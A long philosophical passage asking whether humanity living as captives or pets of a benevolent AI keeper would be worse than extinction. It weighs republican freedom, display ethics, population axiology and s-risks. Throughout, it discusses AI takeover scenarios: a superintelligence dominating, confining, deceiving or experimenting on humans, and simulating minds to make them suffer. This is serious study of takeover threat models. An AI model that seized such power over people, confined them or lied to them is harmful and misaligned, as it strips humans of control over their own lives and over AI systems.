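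Whatever is bad about captivity must still outweigh the captives' pleasure, unless that pleasure is worth less than it seems. The philosopher Fred Feldman has described a version of hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when what a person is pleased about is true. Suppose a captive named Tomas has pleasures worth 50 and pains worth 20, for a total of 30. If so many of his pleasures rest on false beliefs that together they count for only 30% of their value, they are worth 15, and his life is worth -5. Captivity could therefore make his life bad overall by reducing the value of his pleasures while his pains still count in full, even if it is not a great evil in itself.

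That would be a serious argument about a captive inside a complete illusion, but it is weaker about Tomas, because most of what he enjoys, such as food, sunshine, jokes and his wife's company, doesn't depend on any belief about who runs the world. And if false beliefs make his pleasures count for less, they should presumably do the same to some of his sorrows.

If domination alone can make a contented life worse than death, the consequences are hard to accept. On the deprivation account, death benefits anyone whose remaining years would total less than zero. If Ruth's captivity outweighs her contentment, killing her painlessly in her sleep would benefit her, even though she loves her garden and would beg the killer not to do it. The same would apply to many people in history, such as contented serfs under a lord's power and contented wives in the many countries where the law let husbands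 control their property and movements. They deserved better, but few of us would tell them that they would have been better off dead. An AI's control could be far more complete than any lord's, and perhaps correspondingly worse. But it would have to be bad enough to outweigh everything the captive enjoys, and the main evidence for that is that outsiders find the thought of such a life repellent.

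Douglass's own life is better evidence. After he learned to read and understood what slavery was, he envied other slaves their ignorance and often wished himself dead. He wrote that he would have killed himself, or done something that got him killed, if he had not hoped to be free. One could treat this as an informed judgment of life in slavery and apply it to captives who don't yet know enough to judge for themselves. But much of his misery came from what he had learned. If captives' lives become worse than nonexistence only when they discover the truth, a keeper that cares about their welfare has a reason to lie to them.

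## Is it bad to be owned or displayed by a kind keeper?

In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), Torvald Helmer adores his wife Nora, gives her money and calls her his squirrel and his skylark. He also forbids her to eat macaroons, and the law and customs of the time would let him forbid her much more. Nora does more or less as she likes, but only as long as Torvald doesn't mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the couple in *Just Freedom* (2014) to show how someone can be unfree even though the person with power over her treats her well.

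### Kind masters

Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a theory of freedom with roots in ancient Rome. The more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called "negative liberty", is that people are free as long as nobody obstructs them. Republicans think that people are free only if nobody could obstruct them at will. Their standard example is the slave, who they think is unfree however much latitude his master gives him, as Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination*. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) says that freedom means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

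Republicans call this subjection domination. Pettit says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can interfere or not as it pleases, without having to respect the interests of the people affected as they see them. A rider who lets the reins go slack still dominates the horse because he can pull them in at any moment.

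Someone can also interfere without dominating. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes someone else's favourite seat on the Metro. The passenger spoils the other person's plans but has no power over them. A government that taxes its citizens doesn't dominate them either, provided they can effectively contest what it does. Captives in a human zoo, by definition, can't remove their keeper, so on the republican theory they are unfree however pleasant the zoo is.

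### Sparrow's case against a friendly AI

Much thinking about the dangers of AI has aimed at "friendly AI", a superintelligence that would care about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success wouldn't save us, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in order to criticise it. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

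1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that could interfere arbitrarily in our choices would dominate us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that the fourth premise holds even though a friendly AI would presumably interfere only for people's good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It wouldn't be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and listen to the answer. He says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", so people must be able to stop a ruler whose reasons don't convince them. They couldn't overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort.

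Suppose the AI's designers could guarantee that it would never want to hurt anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could "eat" them if it wanted to. Only an AI unable to act against human interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with its desires fixed in this way would count as an agent. Fixing its desires would also be risky, since the machine's idea of our interests might differ from our own.

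Pettit's rough test for domination, the eyeball test, is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people living under a superintelligence would pander to it, as dogs do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. That would lower their welfare on any theory of welfare. But the test misses some cases. Tomas, who doesn't know he has a keeper, can look everyone he knows in the eye. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a paper on race, gender and republicanism, distinguishes being unfree from feeling unfree. If the republicans are right, Tomas is unfree without feeling it.

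A keeper might itself be subject to rules. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, suggests that a group of AIs could set up institutions that limit what any of them may do to humans, perhaps because some of the AIs cared about human flourishing. Anti-cruelty laws protect dogs similarly. Such laws could make captives much safer, but on Pettit's view people are free of domination only if they have some control over the power others hold over them, and dogs have no control over the law. A formal veto might not give human captives that control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a superintelligence with an independent central bank, which legislators can rein in by changing its mandate, and occasionally do. A right to override a superintelligence would mean little if humans couldn't exercise it in practice.

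### The comparison with God

Luck replies to Sparrow by applying Sparrow's argument about AI to God. God, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him, is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal, and if kindness doesn't stop an AI from dominating people, God's goodness doesn't stop him from dominating them either. So if Sparrow is right, we should also want God not to exist. Luck thinks that people who want there to be a God, including some who don't believe in one, must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

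He rejects the first premise because he doubts that we should want to be completely free, though he doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. He imagines two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one, the superintelligence can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while a well-motivated power can still interfere when that is right.

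He finds support in the ordinary case of parents. Anca Gheaus, a political philosopher, argues that making it impossible for parents to misuse their power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Parents should therefore dominate their children as little as they can, but can't avoid doing so altogether.

The comparison with God exposes a weakness in the republican argument. If power is all that matters, a perfectly good ruler is as objectionable as one who merely happens to be behaving well, which is hard to believe. But this does little to defend an actual AI. Swinburne derives God's goodness from his other attributes, on the grounds that a being who knows what is best and is free from irrational influences will do what is best. We can't derive a machine's goodness that way, because its friendliness would depend on how its training had gone. *There is no "AI" in "Freedom"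 or in "God"* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki 2024), a short reply to Luck, calls his approach highly problematic if we understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. Luck himself isn't very confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

Some people would also accept the conclusion about God. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God and doesn't want the universe to be like that.

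Luck defends an AI ruler that leaves people as free as it can and steps in only when it has good moral reasons. A zookeeper usually doesn't fit that description. An AI that confines people for its research or to entertain visitors takes away their freedom for its own purposes. Luck's defence might cover the hidden AI in Tegmark's "Protector God" scenario, but not an ordinary human zoo. Comparing the zookeeper to a parent doesn't do much to justify captivity either, since parents are supposed to prepare their children to leave.

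A reader commenting on thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that an airline passenger is in some sense the pilot's pet, since the pilot could fly into a mountain or cut off the oxygen, yet nobody thinks it a disaster that the pilot is in charge. Another reader answers that passengers give up power only for a while, to someone who is still accountable to society. A captive would have no one to appeal to who could hold the keeper accountable, and the captivity might never end.

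### Can anyone be free of domination?

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that no society can provide the freedom from domination that Pettit calls for. To be safe from domination by their government, the people must together be strong enough to resist it. But then they are also strong enough to dominate any individual among them, so every citizen is at someone's mercy under any constitution.

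If Simpson is right, everyone is already dominated, and captives are dominated much more. Pettit can accept part of this, because he thinks domination comes in degrees, and a crowd that must first organise itself is less of a threat than a keeper who can act alone. But since ordinary lives contain some domination, anyone who thinks it can make a life worse than no life at all has to explain how much it would take.

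Niko Kolodny (*The Pecking Order*, 2023) thinks republicans are right that something is wrong in these cases but mistaken about what it is. On his account, people have a complaint against being someone else's inferior. In *Replies*, he lists three ways of being above others: having greater power, greater authority, or greater regard that one hasn't merited. Some features of a relationship, such as being able to leave it, make inferiority less objectionable.

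A kind keeper also does badly by this standard, because its power is overwhelming and its captives can't leave. But unlike Pettit's account, Kolodny's makes the keeper's attitude matter. Captives would have less to complain of under an AI that took them seriously than under an equally powerful one that found them comical. It is less clear how the account applies to an AI that really is superior to humans in most respects, since the extra regard it gets might be merited.

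### Happy pets

On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, a commenter discussing Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* takes the opposing view: "It's better to be a happy pet than to be dead." Another commenter had suggested that humans could avoid becoming pets only if the AI respected their property rights, and asked whether people could ever run a society that respected the property rights of dogs. It would be hard to confirm that a dog had agreed to a sale and wasn't being cheated.

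The first commenter doesn't see why human values should rule out being a pet. If those values come from evolution, we would have an aversion to being a pet only if it had helped our ancestors reproduce. They never met an AI, and the closest they came was living under much more powerful people. Genghis Khan left many descendants, but the people under him had a much better chance of leaving their own if they followed him than if they rebelled.

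Shard theory holds that values come from experience instead. If so, most people should have warm feelings about dependence as well as resentful ones, because nearly everyone starts life in the care of powerful agents, their parents. The commenter thinks that once a superintelligence was in charge, people would treat the resentment as unhelpful and let it go, since the alternative might be death or living wild in an AI-run nature reserve. Many people today depend on others to live, and their lives still have value.

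Genghis Khan is a late and unusual example, however. Humans lived in small bands for most of their evolution, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that members of such bands often joined forces to mock, expel or even kill anyone who tried to dominate them. If he is right, resentment of masters may be as old as obedience to them. But even knowing exactly where the feeling came from wouldn't show whether being a pet is bad for a person, because we may have evolved some fears that are no use to us and may lack others that we need.

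*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on AI and human autonomy, discusses the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that some slaves were happy, and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. This did not excuse slavery. The slaveholders were comparing slavery with freedom, which they could have granted at any time, whereas the LessWrong commenter is comparing life as a pet with death, so one can consistently reject the slaveholders' claim and accept the commenter's. The commenter also allows that an international treaty to stop superintelligence development might be right if it gave people time to build AIs that cared more about human thriving.

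It is harder to say what "happy" means. People who love their dogs still have them neutered, choose their mates and decide when to put them down. Another participant mentions the Superhappies, aliens in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, who care about humans but not in the way humans want. In the story they propose to rid humanity of pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, whether or not humanity agrees. A kind keeper would act on its own idea of what is good for its pets, so the commenter's claim is most likely to hold if the pets share that idea.

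One reply in the same discussion defines pets differently, as people who may have great freedom in their personal lives but whose choices no longer affect civilisation's direction. Bales calls this loss of influence disenfranchisement, and distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build flourishing lives for themselves. A kind keeper could disenfranchise humanity completely without incapacitating anyone. Most people alive today have almost no individual influence over civilisation, and few of them would rather not exist for that reason. If being a pet meant only disenfranchisement, the commenter's view would be very hard to reject.

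### On display

A keeper could own people without displaying them. Philosophers have mostly discussed what display adds to confinement when writing about zoos, although zoo animals can't object to what visitors think of them.

In *Against Zoos* (1985), Dale Jamieson argues that there is a moral presumption against keeping wild animals in captivity, because captivity takes away their liberty to find food, form their own social groups and behave as they naturally would. Zoos could overcome this presumption only with important benefits, such as education, research or saving species, and he thinks they mostly don't. He also objects that zoos give visitors a false idea of their place in nature by suggesting that animals exist for human purposes. This objection is about visitors' beliefs, so it would apply even if every animal were content and unaware of being watched.

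Jamieson also considers whether captivity is worse than extinction. He asks whether, if mountain gorillas could survive only in zoos, it would really be better for them to live in places people had designed for them than never to be born. He suspects that those who say yes are sacrificing individual gorillas for the sake of the species, but he leaves the question open. His presumption against captivity can't settle it, because a presumption in favour of liberty doesn't show how bad life is without it.

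Alasdair Cochrane disagrees with Jamieson about liberty. In *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (2009), he argues that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, because they can't form, revise and pursue their own plans of life. Confinement harms them only if it makes them suffer or stops them from doing things they enjoy, so a good enough zoo might do them no wrong. Humans can make such plans, so the argument doesn't justify a human zoo. That would be true even if a superintelligence found our plans as simple as we find a dog's, because Cochrane's test is only whether a creature can make them. The argument could cover humans only if a keeper bred them until they could no longer plan their lives, which most of us would call one of the worst things it could do to them.

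In an essay in *The Ethics of Captivity* (2014), Lori Gruen argues that animals have a kind of dignity, which people fail to respect when they make animals perform or dress them up to be laughed at. She thinks this dignity depends on how others see and treat an animal, so it doesn't matter whether the animal knows it looks ridiculous. Critics may reply that a bear in a skirt has lost nothing it could care about, and that what is offended is the onlookers' sense of decency.

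Human cases make Gruen's view easier to accept. If a landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bathroom, he wrongs her even if she never finds out and he never shows anyone the film. The philosopher Stanley Benn, writing in the 1970s, thought secret watching is wrong because it deceives a person about her situation and so defeats her attempts to choose how to act in it. Tomas, for example, may behave as he does only because he thinks he is alone. Most people would also think it wrong to exhibit a patient in a permanent coma, even though the patient can't be deceived. So display can wrong people who don't understand it, though it is much less clear that it makes their lives worse.

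If captives understand the display, it can also hurt them directly. They may feel ashamed, change how they behave to avoid laughter, or come to share the visitors' low opinion of them. Ota Benga's defenders objected mainly to what his exhibition implied about him and his people. An AI keeper might have no visitors, or only visitors who admired humans, as tourists admire the gorillas they hike to see in Rwanda. Admiration is better than contempt, but the captives would still have no say in who looked at them. A kind keeper could mostly fix this by letting them close the curtains whenever they wanted.

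Display without confinement is seldom a disaster. Strangers stare at famous actors for years, and tourists photograph the Amish, but the actors and the Amish can go home and shut the door. This suggests that most of the harm of a human zoo would come from the confinement and the keeper's power over the captives. Display would add to that harm to the extent that the captives minded it or the visitors held them in contempt. If a captive's life was otherwise good, being on show would probably have to be extremely humiliating to make it worse than no life.

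### Unfree or extinct

Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider whether to do research on AI at all if it might lead to superintelligence. If people take that advice, humanity survives with no keeper. He doesn't argue that extinction would be better than being a pet. He allows that "there might be some circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pet", although he calls the prospect a threat and not a promise.

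Luck illustrates the gap with an analogy. Suppose the worst that could happen on a flight was a crash that killed everyone, and the best was a hijacking that ended with everyone walking off after a few traumatic days. You wouldn't board the plane, whatever the odds. But once you were on it, your reasons for not boarding wouldn't be reasons to prefer the crash.

Sparrow's argument would support a preference for extinction only if domination by a kind keeper were bad enough to outweigh everything good about the captives' lives and whatever is bad about human extinction. Pettit's theory doesn't establish this. It ranks a free life above a dominated one that is otherwise the same, but it doesn't rank either against no life.

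The answer also depends on whether the aim is to increase freedom or to reduce domination. Extinction would prevent humans from being dominated, but it would leave nobody to be free. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, a defence of the republican view, says that social structures should maximise the non-domination a person can expect to enjoy. Only people who exist can enjoy it, so extinction is no better than captivity by that measure, and captives would still have their friends and gardens.

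Someone who wanted only to minimise domination would instead rank extinction above captivity, since an empty world contains no domination. But that aim has odd results outside captivity too. If Gheaus is right that even good parents can't avoid dominating their children, the same person would have a reason not to have children.

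## How does a population of captives weigh against no population?

A zoo that lasts would hold far more people over its history than on any one day. If 100,000 captives live for 80 years each and their number stays steady for a million years, the zoo would hold 1.25 billion people over that time. In the extinction future, none of them would exist. Comparing the two futures therefore means deciding how much it matters, if at all, that people come into existence and have good or bad lives.

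Philosophers call a theory that answers this question a population axiology. Greaves explains in the survey *Population axiology* that such a theory ranks whole histories of the universe from better to worse, including histories in which different numbers of people ever live. The theory doesn't by itself determine how anyone should act.

Two versions of the zoo illustrate the disagreements. In case A, every captive has a lifetime welfare of +2, slightly above the neutral level of zero. In case B, 95% still have +2, but the other 5%, or 62.5 million people, have -50, perhaps because the keeper uses them in painful experiments. The average in case B is -0.6. Extinction counts as zero, on the assumption that the end of humanity isn't bad in itself.

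### Totals and critical levels

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if its sum of welfare is larger. The sum in case A is 1.25 billion × 2 = 2.5 billion, so case A is better than extinction. In case B, the contented captives contribute 2.375 billion and the tormented ones -3.125 billion. The total is -0.75 billion, so extinction is better than case B, even though 19 out of 20 captives live exactly as they do in case A.

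The total view implies that for any population of, say, ten billion people with wonderful lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living (Parfit 2004, *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*). Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, though Henry Sidgwick had already noticed it in 1874, according to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*.

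Critical-level theories avoid the conclusion by holding that a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. The life's contribution is its welfare minus that level. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed such a theory in 1984, and the philosopher John Broome developed the idea in *Weighing Lives* (2004). With a critical level of 3, case A scores (2 - 3) × 1.25 billion = -1.25 billion, and case B scores -4.5 billion. Extinction scores zero, so on this view it is better than either case, even though everyone in case A has a life that is good for them.

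Critical-level theories have an unwelcome implication of their own, the Sadistic Conclusion, which is that adding tormented people can be better than adding a larger number of people whose lives are worth living. A zoo that held only 20 million people, all at -50, would score -53 × 20 million, or -1.06 billion. That is better than case A's -1.25 billion, although nobody in case A is miserable. *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues that this threatens critical-level theories less than it seems to, but the ranking is very hard to believe.

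Greaves describes the resulting dilemma. A low critical level leads to a close variant of the Repugnant Conclusion, involving lives just above that level, and a high one makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. With a level of 1, case A would score +1.25 billion and rank above extinction. We could know everything about the captives' lives and still not know whether the right level was 1 or 3.

### The average and the past

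On the average view, an outcome is better the higher its average welfare. An empty world has no average, so a captive population can't be compared with extinction unless we also count people who lived earlier. Greaves averages over everyone who ever lives. Parfit points out that averaging only over people alive at the time would imply that it would be better if everyone except the best-off died.

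We therefore have to assume how many people lived before the zoo and how well they lived. Suppose there were 100 billion, and that their lives were the same whichever future follows. The table gives average welfare across all human lives under three guesses about how well those 100 billion lived.

| If humanity goes extinct | If case A follows | If case B follows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.78 | 19.75 |
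| 1 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| -1 | -0.96 | -0.995 |

On the average view, even the mild zoo is worse than extinction if past people had good lives, because it lowers the average. But if their lives were bad enough, a zoo that torments 62.5 million people raises the average and so is better than extinction. It seems absurd that the misery of medieval peasants could count in favour of tormenting captives. Parfit objected to the average view on the grounds that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children" (quoted in Mogensen 2022, *The weight of suffering*).

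Some philosophers have proposed a compromise called variable-value theories, which work like the total view when few people have ever lived and like the average view when many have. Because 100 billion people have already lived, such a theory would probably give much the same answers as the average view.

### The procreation asymmetry

All these theories hold that creating a person with a good life can make the world better. Many people disagree. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Few people who hold this view are also neutral about making miserable people. The combination of these two attitudes is called the procreation asymmetry, and Benatar uses it to defend his own view. Jeff McMahan, who named it in 1981, allowed that a good life might be a weak reason to create someone.

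If only miserable lives count, case A scores zero and case B scores -3.125 billion. The mild zoo is then no better than extinction, and would still score zero even if each inhabitant had a welfare of 70.

This neutrality is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Broome's objection, which Greaves sets out, applies to a keeper. Suppose the keeper can create one more captive with a welfare of 5, create the same captive with a welfare of 100, or create nobody. If creating her leaves the world exactly as good as before in either case, the world where she has 5 must be exactly as good as the one where she has 100, but the second is obviously better.

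One way to avoid this problem is to deny that worlds with different people in them can be ranked at all. Case A would then be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor equally good. But the same view implies that a future full of blissful people is no better than one in which entirely different people live in hell, which is even harder to accept than the original problem.

Another approach compares each person's welfare with the best she could have had, and ranks outcomes by how little people fall short. If the keeper could have given each captive in case A a free life worth 70, each falls short by 68, for a total of 85 billion. Nobody falls short in an empty world, so extinction ranks higher. But if captivity at +2 was the best any of them could have had, the shortfall is zero and the zoo ties with extinction. Most theories let us ignore free human life when we compare a zoo with an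 empty world. On this approach we can't, because a life that is good for the person living it can count against an outcome just because a better one was available to her.

If happy lives count for nothing and miserable lives count in full, a world of ten billion flourishing free people and one miserable person has a negative total, which makes it worse than extinction. Defenders of this view can reply that good lives may outweigh bad ones without being a reason to create anyone, but then they need a more complicated theory than adding up the misery.

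### Zero, offsetting and time

Adding a zoo between the two cases shows how sensitive the results are. In this zoo, 3% of the captives have a welfare of -50 and the rest have +2. The scores are in billions, with extinction at zero.

| View | Nobody miserable (A) | 3% miserable | 5% miserable (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +2.5 | +0.55 | -0.75 |
| Critical level of 3 | -1.25 | -3.2 | -4.5 |
| Only miserable lives count | 0 | -1.875 | -3.125 |

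On the total view, one tormented captive cancels out 25 contented ones, so the zoo is worse than extinction once more than 1 captive in 26 is tormented. Anyone defending captivity on this view therefore has to show that the keeper treats nearly everyone tolerably, not just that most captives are content. If good lives can't offset bad ones, a single tormented captive makes the zoo worse than extinction.

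The position of the neutral level matters just as much. Suppose we misjudged it and the captives in case A have a welfare of -1. The total falls from 2.5 billion to -1.25 billion. The critical-level theory gave the same score, but on that theory the captives' lives made the world worse despite being good for them, whereas here their lives are bad for them. Neither hospital surveys nor studies of prisoners can locate the neutral level to within three points on a scale where a typical free life scores 70. So even someone certain of the total view couldn't be certain that case A was better than extinction.

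If conditions stay the same, a zoo that lasts two million years instead of one has twice the score, good or bad, on each view in the table. If a keeper could maintain its zoo for a billion years, a small mistake about the neutral level would produce an enormous error in the score. On the average view, a longer zoo instead moves the average closer to the captives' own level. If past people averaged 20, a million years of case A would barely change the average, but 100 million years would halve it to 10.

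Several philosophers have proved that no theory can avoid all of these drawbacks. Their impossibility theorems show that no theory can satisfy every principle on a short list that nearly everyone finds compelling, such as avoiding both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. To Greaves, the choice of theory seems to come down to which intuition one is least reluctant to give up. How case A compares with extinction depends on that choice. Case B is worse than extinction on all three views in the table. On the average view, and probably on variable-value theories too, the answer depends on how well people lived in the past. A theory that doesn't rank worlds with different people in them can't compare either case with extinction.

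### Muzak and potatoes

Parfit imagines the enormous population of the Repugnant Conclusion as people who never suffer, but who have nothing to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes". Muzak is the bland recorded music played in shops and lifts. A life can also be barely worth living because its ecstasies just make up for its agonies, but Parfit chose the painless, drab kind. Captives could have lives like this if their keeper fed them and kept them healthy but took no further interest in them.

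Suppose humanity can either surrender to an AI keeper and live on in drab captivity, with lives worth 2 each, or resist, which will give ten billion people free lives worth 70 each before the AI wins and everyone dies. The free lives add up to 700 billion. Case A's zoo would have to run for 280 million years to match that. On the total view, surrender would be the better choice if the zoo ran longer than that.

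Parfit compares this to a choice within a single life. He could have another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he calls the Century of Ecstasy, or he could live forever on muzak and potatoes, which he calls the Drab Eternity. He would choose the century because he thinks it is better in kind, and no amount of the lesser good would equal it. He denies that the two can be added on one scale. If they could, the small value of each drab day would eventually add up to more than the value of the century.

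Parfit then tries a similar claim about whole populations, which he calls perfectionism: losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse, even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. In his example, Mozart's music is lost first, then Haydn's, then Venice and then Verona, and each loss brings large benefits to the worst off. A perfectionist would reject even the first of these trades. If perfectionism is right, no amount of drab captive life makes up for losing the best things, and humanity should prefer to end with its last free generation rather than survive in captivity.

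Parfit had doubts about this view. Great suffering surely matters more than great music, so a perfectionist needs to explain how the two compare. The quality of music also declines gradually from Mozart to muzak, so it is hard to say why an enormous amount of the nearly best couldn't make up for a little of the best. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed "crazy" to him, but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Other philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, think we should accept the conclusion and blame our dislike of it on bias. We may, for instance, be bad at imagining very large numbers.

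The drabness of captive life gives a perfectionist a strong reason to prefer freedom to captivity, but no reason to prefer extinction to captivity. A perfectionist favours a free century over a drab zoo because the free century contains Mozart. If the free century is over, or was never possible, the choice is between a zoo and an empty world, and neither contains Mozart.

A keeper could also leave the captives some of the best things in life. Parfit found the Repugnant Conclusion less repugnant if everyone in the huge population had one of the best experiences once in their lives. A preserve whose inhabitants could hear a string quartet, fall in love or prove a theorem would preserve experiences that extinction would end. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for a purpose in life, to describe futures in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost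 their sense of purpose. People could lose it in a comfortable zoo, or without any zoo if machines did everything worthwhile better than they did.

### Small zoos and astronomical suffering

Tormented lives can be a reason for humanity not to continue, whereas drab lives are at worst a weak reason for it to continue. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that if there are fates worse than death for a person, there may be fates worse than extinction for a civilisation. They adapt a chart by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that sorts misfortunes by how many people they affect and how severe they are. For one person, a stolen car is endurable, death is terminal, and extended torture followed by death is "hellish". For the whole world, extinction is terminal and a global hellscape is worse.

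The evidence cited for the personal version includes the Philadelphia hospital survey, though its majorities included patients who rated a condition as equal to death rather than worse. The other evidence is stronger. In several countries, people with incurable conditions have chosen euthanasia when they could have gone on living.

Sotala and Gloor's test for a fate worse than extinction counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as -1 and a life that never happens as 0. An outcome is worse than nobody existing if the unhappy people outnumber the happy ones. They call this a net suffering outcome if it holds at some point in time, and a pan-generational net suffering outcome if it holds over everyone who will ever live. Because the test ignores how happy or unhappy each life is, it would make many cruel zoos look acceptable. Case B, for example, is neither kind of outcome, because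 its happy captives outnumber the miserable ones by 19 to 1. But it is worse than extinction on the total view, because the miserable captives' lives are much further below zero than the others' are above it.

By Sotala and Gloor's definition, an s-risk must involve severe suffering that vastly exceeds all there has been on Earth so far. Case B falls far short of this, with 62.5 million miserable lives spread over a million years. For comparison, Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012 alone. At Case B's rate, the zoo would take 1.6 billion years to produce 100 billion miserable lives.

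Suffering can also be astronomical in a future that is better than extinction. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* points out that in a large enough population, a disaster that affects only a tiny fraction could still cause astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that the energy of a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of them were in agony, that would be ten trillion minds, far more than all the humans who have ever lived. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might still prefer that future to an empty one if the other minds were happy. A future can therefore be an s-risk because of the amount of suffering in it without being worse than extinction, which depends on how its good and bad lives compare.

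A human zoo could become an s-risk if the captives were digital. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through situations to learn about psychology or sociology, and delete them afterwards. He calls this mind crime. A keeper would need food and land for 100,000 people in a preserve, but it could simulate as many people as its computers allowed.

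Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) sorts suffering into three kinds by cause: incidental, as when a keeper hurts people in the course of its research; agential, when someone intends the harm; and natural, like the suffering of wild animals. Recent work has paid particular attention to who might intend harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online essay from February 2026, attributes eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800 largely to fanatical ideologies, which divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them". A participant in the discussion of the essay thinks fanatics are more dangerous than ordinary conquerors, because conquerors have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. If that is right, a keeper that has adopted someone's beliefs about who deserves punishment is more dangerous than one that only wants control.

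Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, are equally worried about AI that does what its makers want. An AI that pursued flawed human values might scale up factory farming, or replicate lives full of severe and chronic suffering, because its makers never prioritised preventing suffering. It might also optimise some other measure and neglect suffering, much as a keeper might take pride in how long its captives lived and overlook how much they suffered. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that it plans to spend 2026 studying how to steer the personas that AI models adopt, and turning its ideas about how AIs should bargain into practical requests to AI companies.

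### Does caring most about suffering favour extinction?

Many people who work on s-risks hold suffering-focused views, which give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On a mild version that counts suffering double, the zoo in which 3% of captives are tormented goes from better than extinction to worse. The strictest version, negative utilitarianism, says that our only aim should be to minimise suffering. If each captive in case A has a good life overall, with pleasures worth 10 and pains worth 8, a negative utilitarian ignores the pleasures and scores the zoo at -10 billion. This resembles Benatar's view that any pain makes a life worse than never existing.

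A more moderate view holds that only the worst suffering is beyond compensation. Mogensen shows that this view follows from two claims many people would accept. One is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives just short of worth living. The other is that however many good lives there are, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them.

The argument also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "better than" is consistent from one comparison to the next, and that people who are the same in both outcomes don't affect the ranking. It then runs as follows:

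1. One tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If a thousand slightly bad lives were at least as bad as one tortured life, a million would be at least as bad as a thousand tortured lives, and so on. Enough slightly bad lives would then be as bad as any number of tortured ones, which contradicts the first claim.
2. Take any number of wonderful lives. By the second claim, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them.
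3. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the wonderful lives too.

If a welfare of -50 is bad enough to count as torture, a single captive at that level makes a zoo worse than extinction, even if billions of others are in ecstasy. Mogensen doesn't claim that we should believe this. Someone who rejects it can accept, as the total view implies, that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones, or can hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Giving up the assumption that we can compare any two populations is of limited help, because the argument still works if we replace the one tortured life with some fixed number of them.

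Some philosophers think our reaction to Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" shows that we already believe something similar. A whole city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar, and a few citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with those who leave because it is wrong to use a child that way, not because her suffering outweighs the city's happiness. His reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city isn't using her. Similarly, if the experiments are what horrify us in case B, we may be judging the keeper's conduct more than the value of the outcome.

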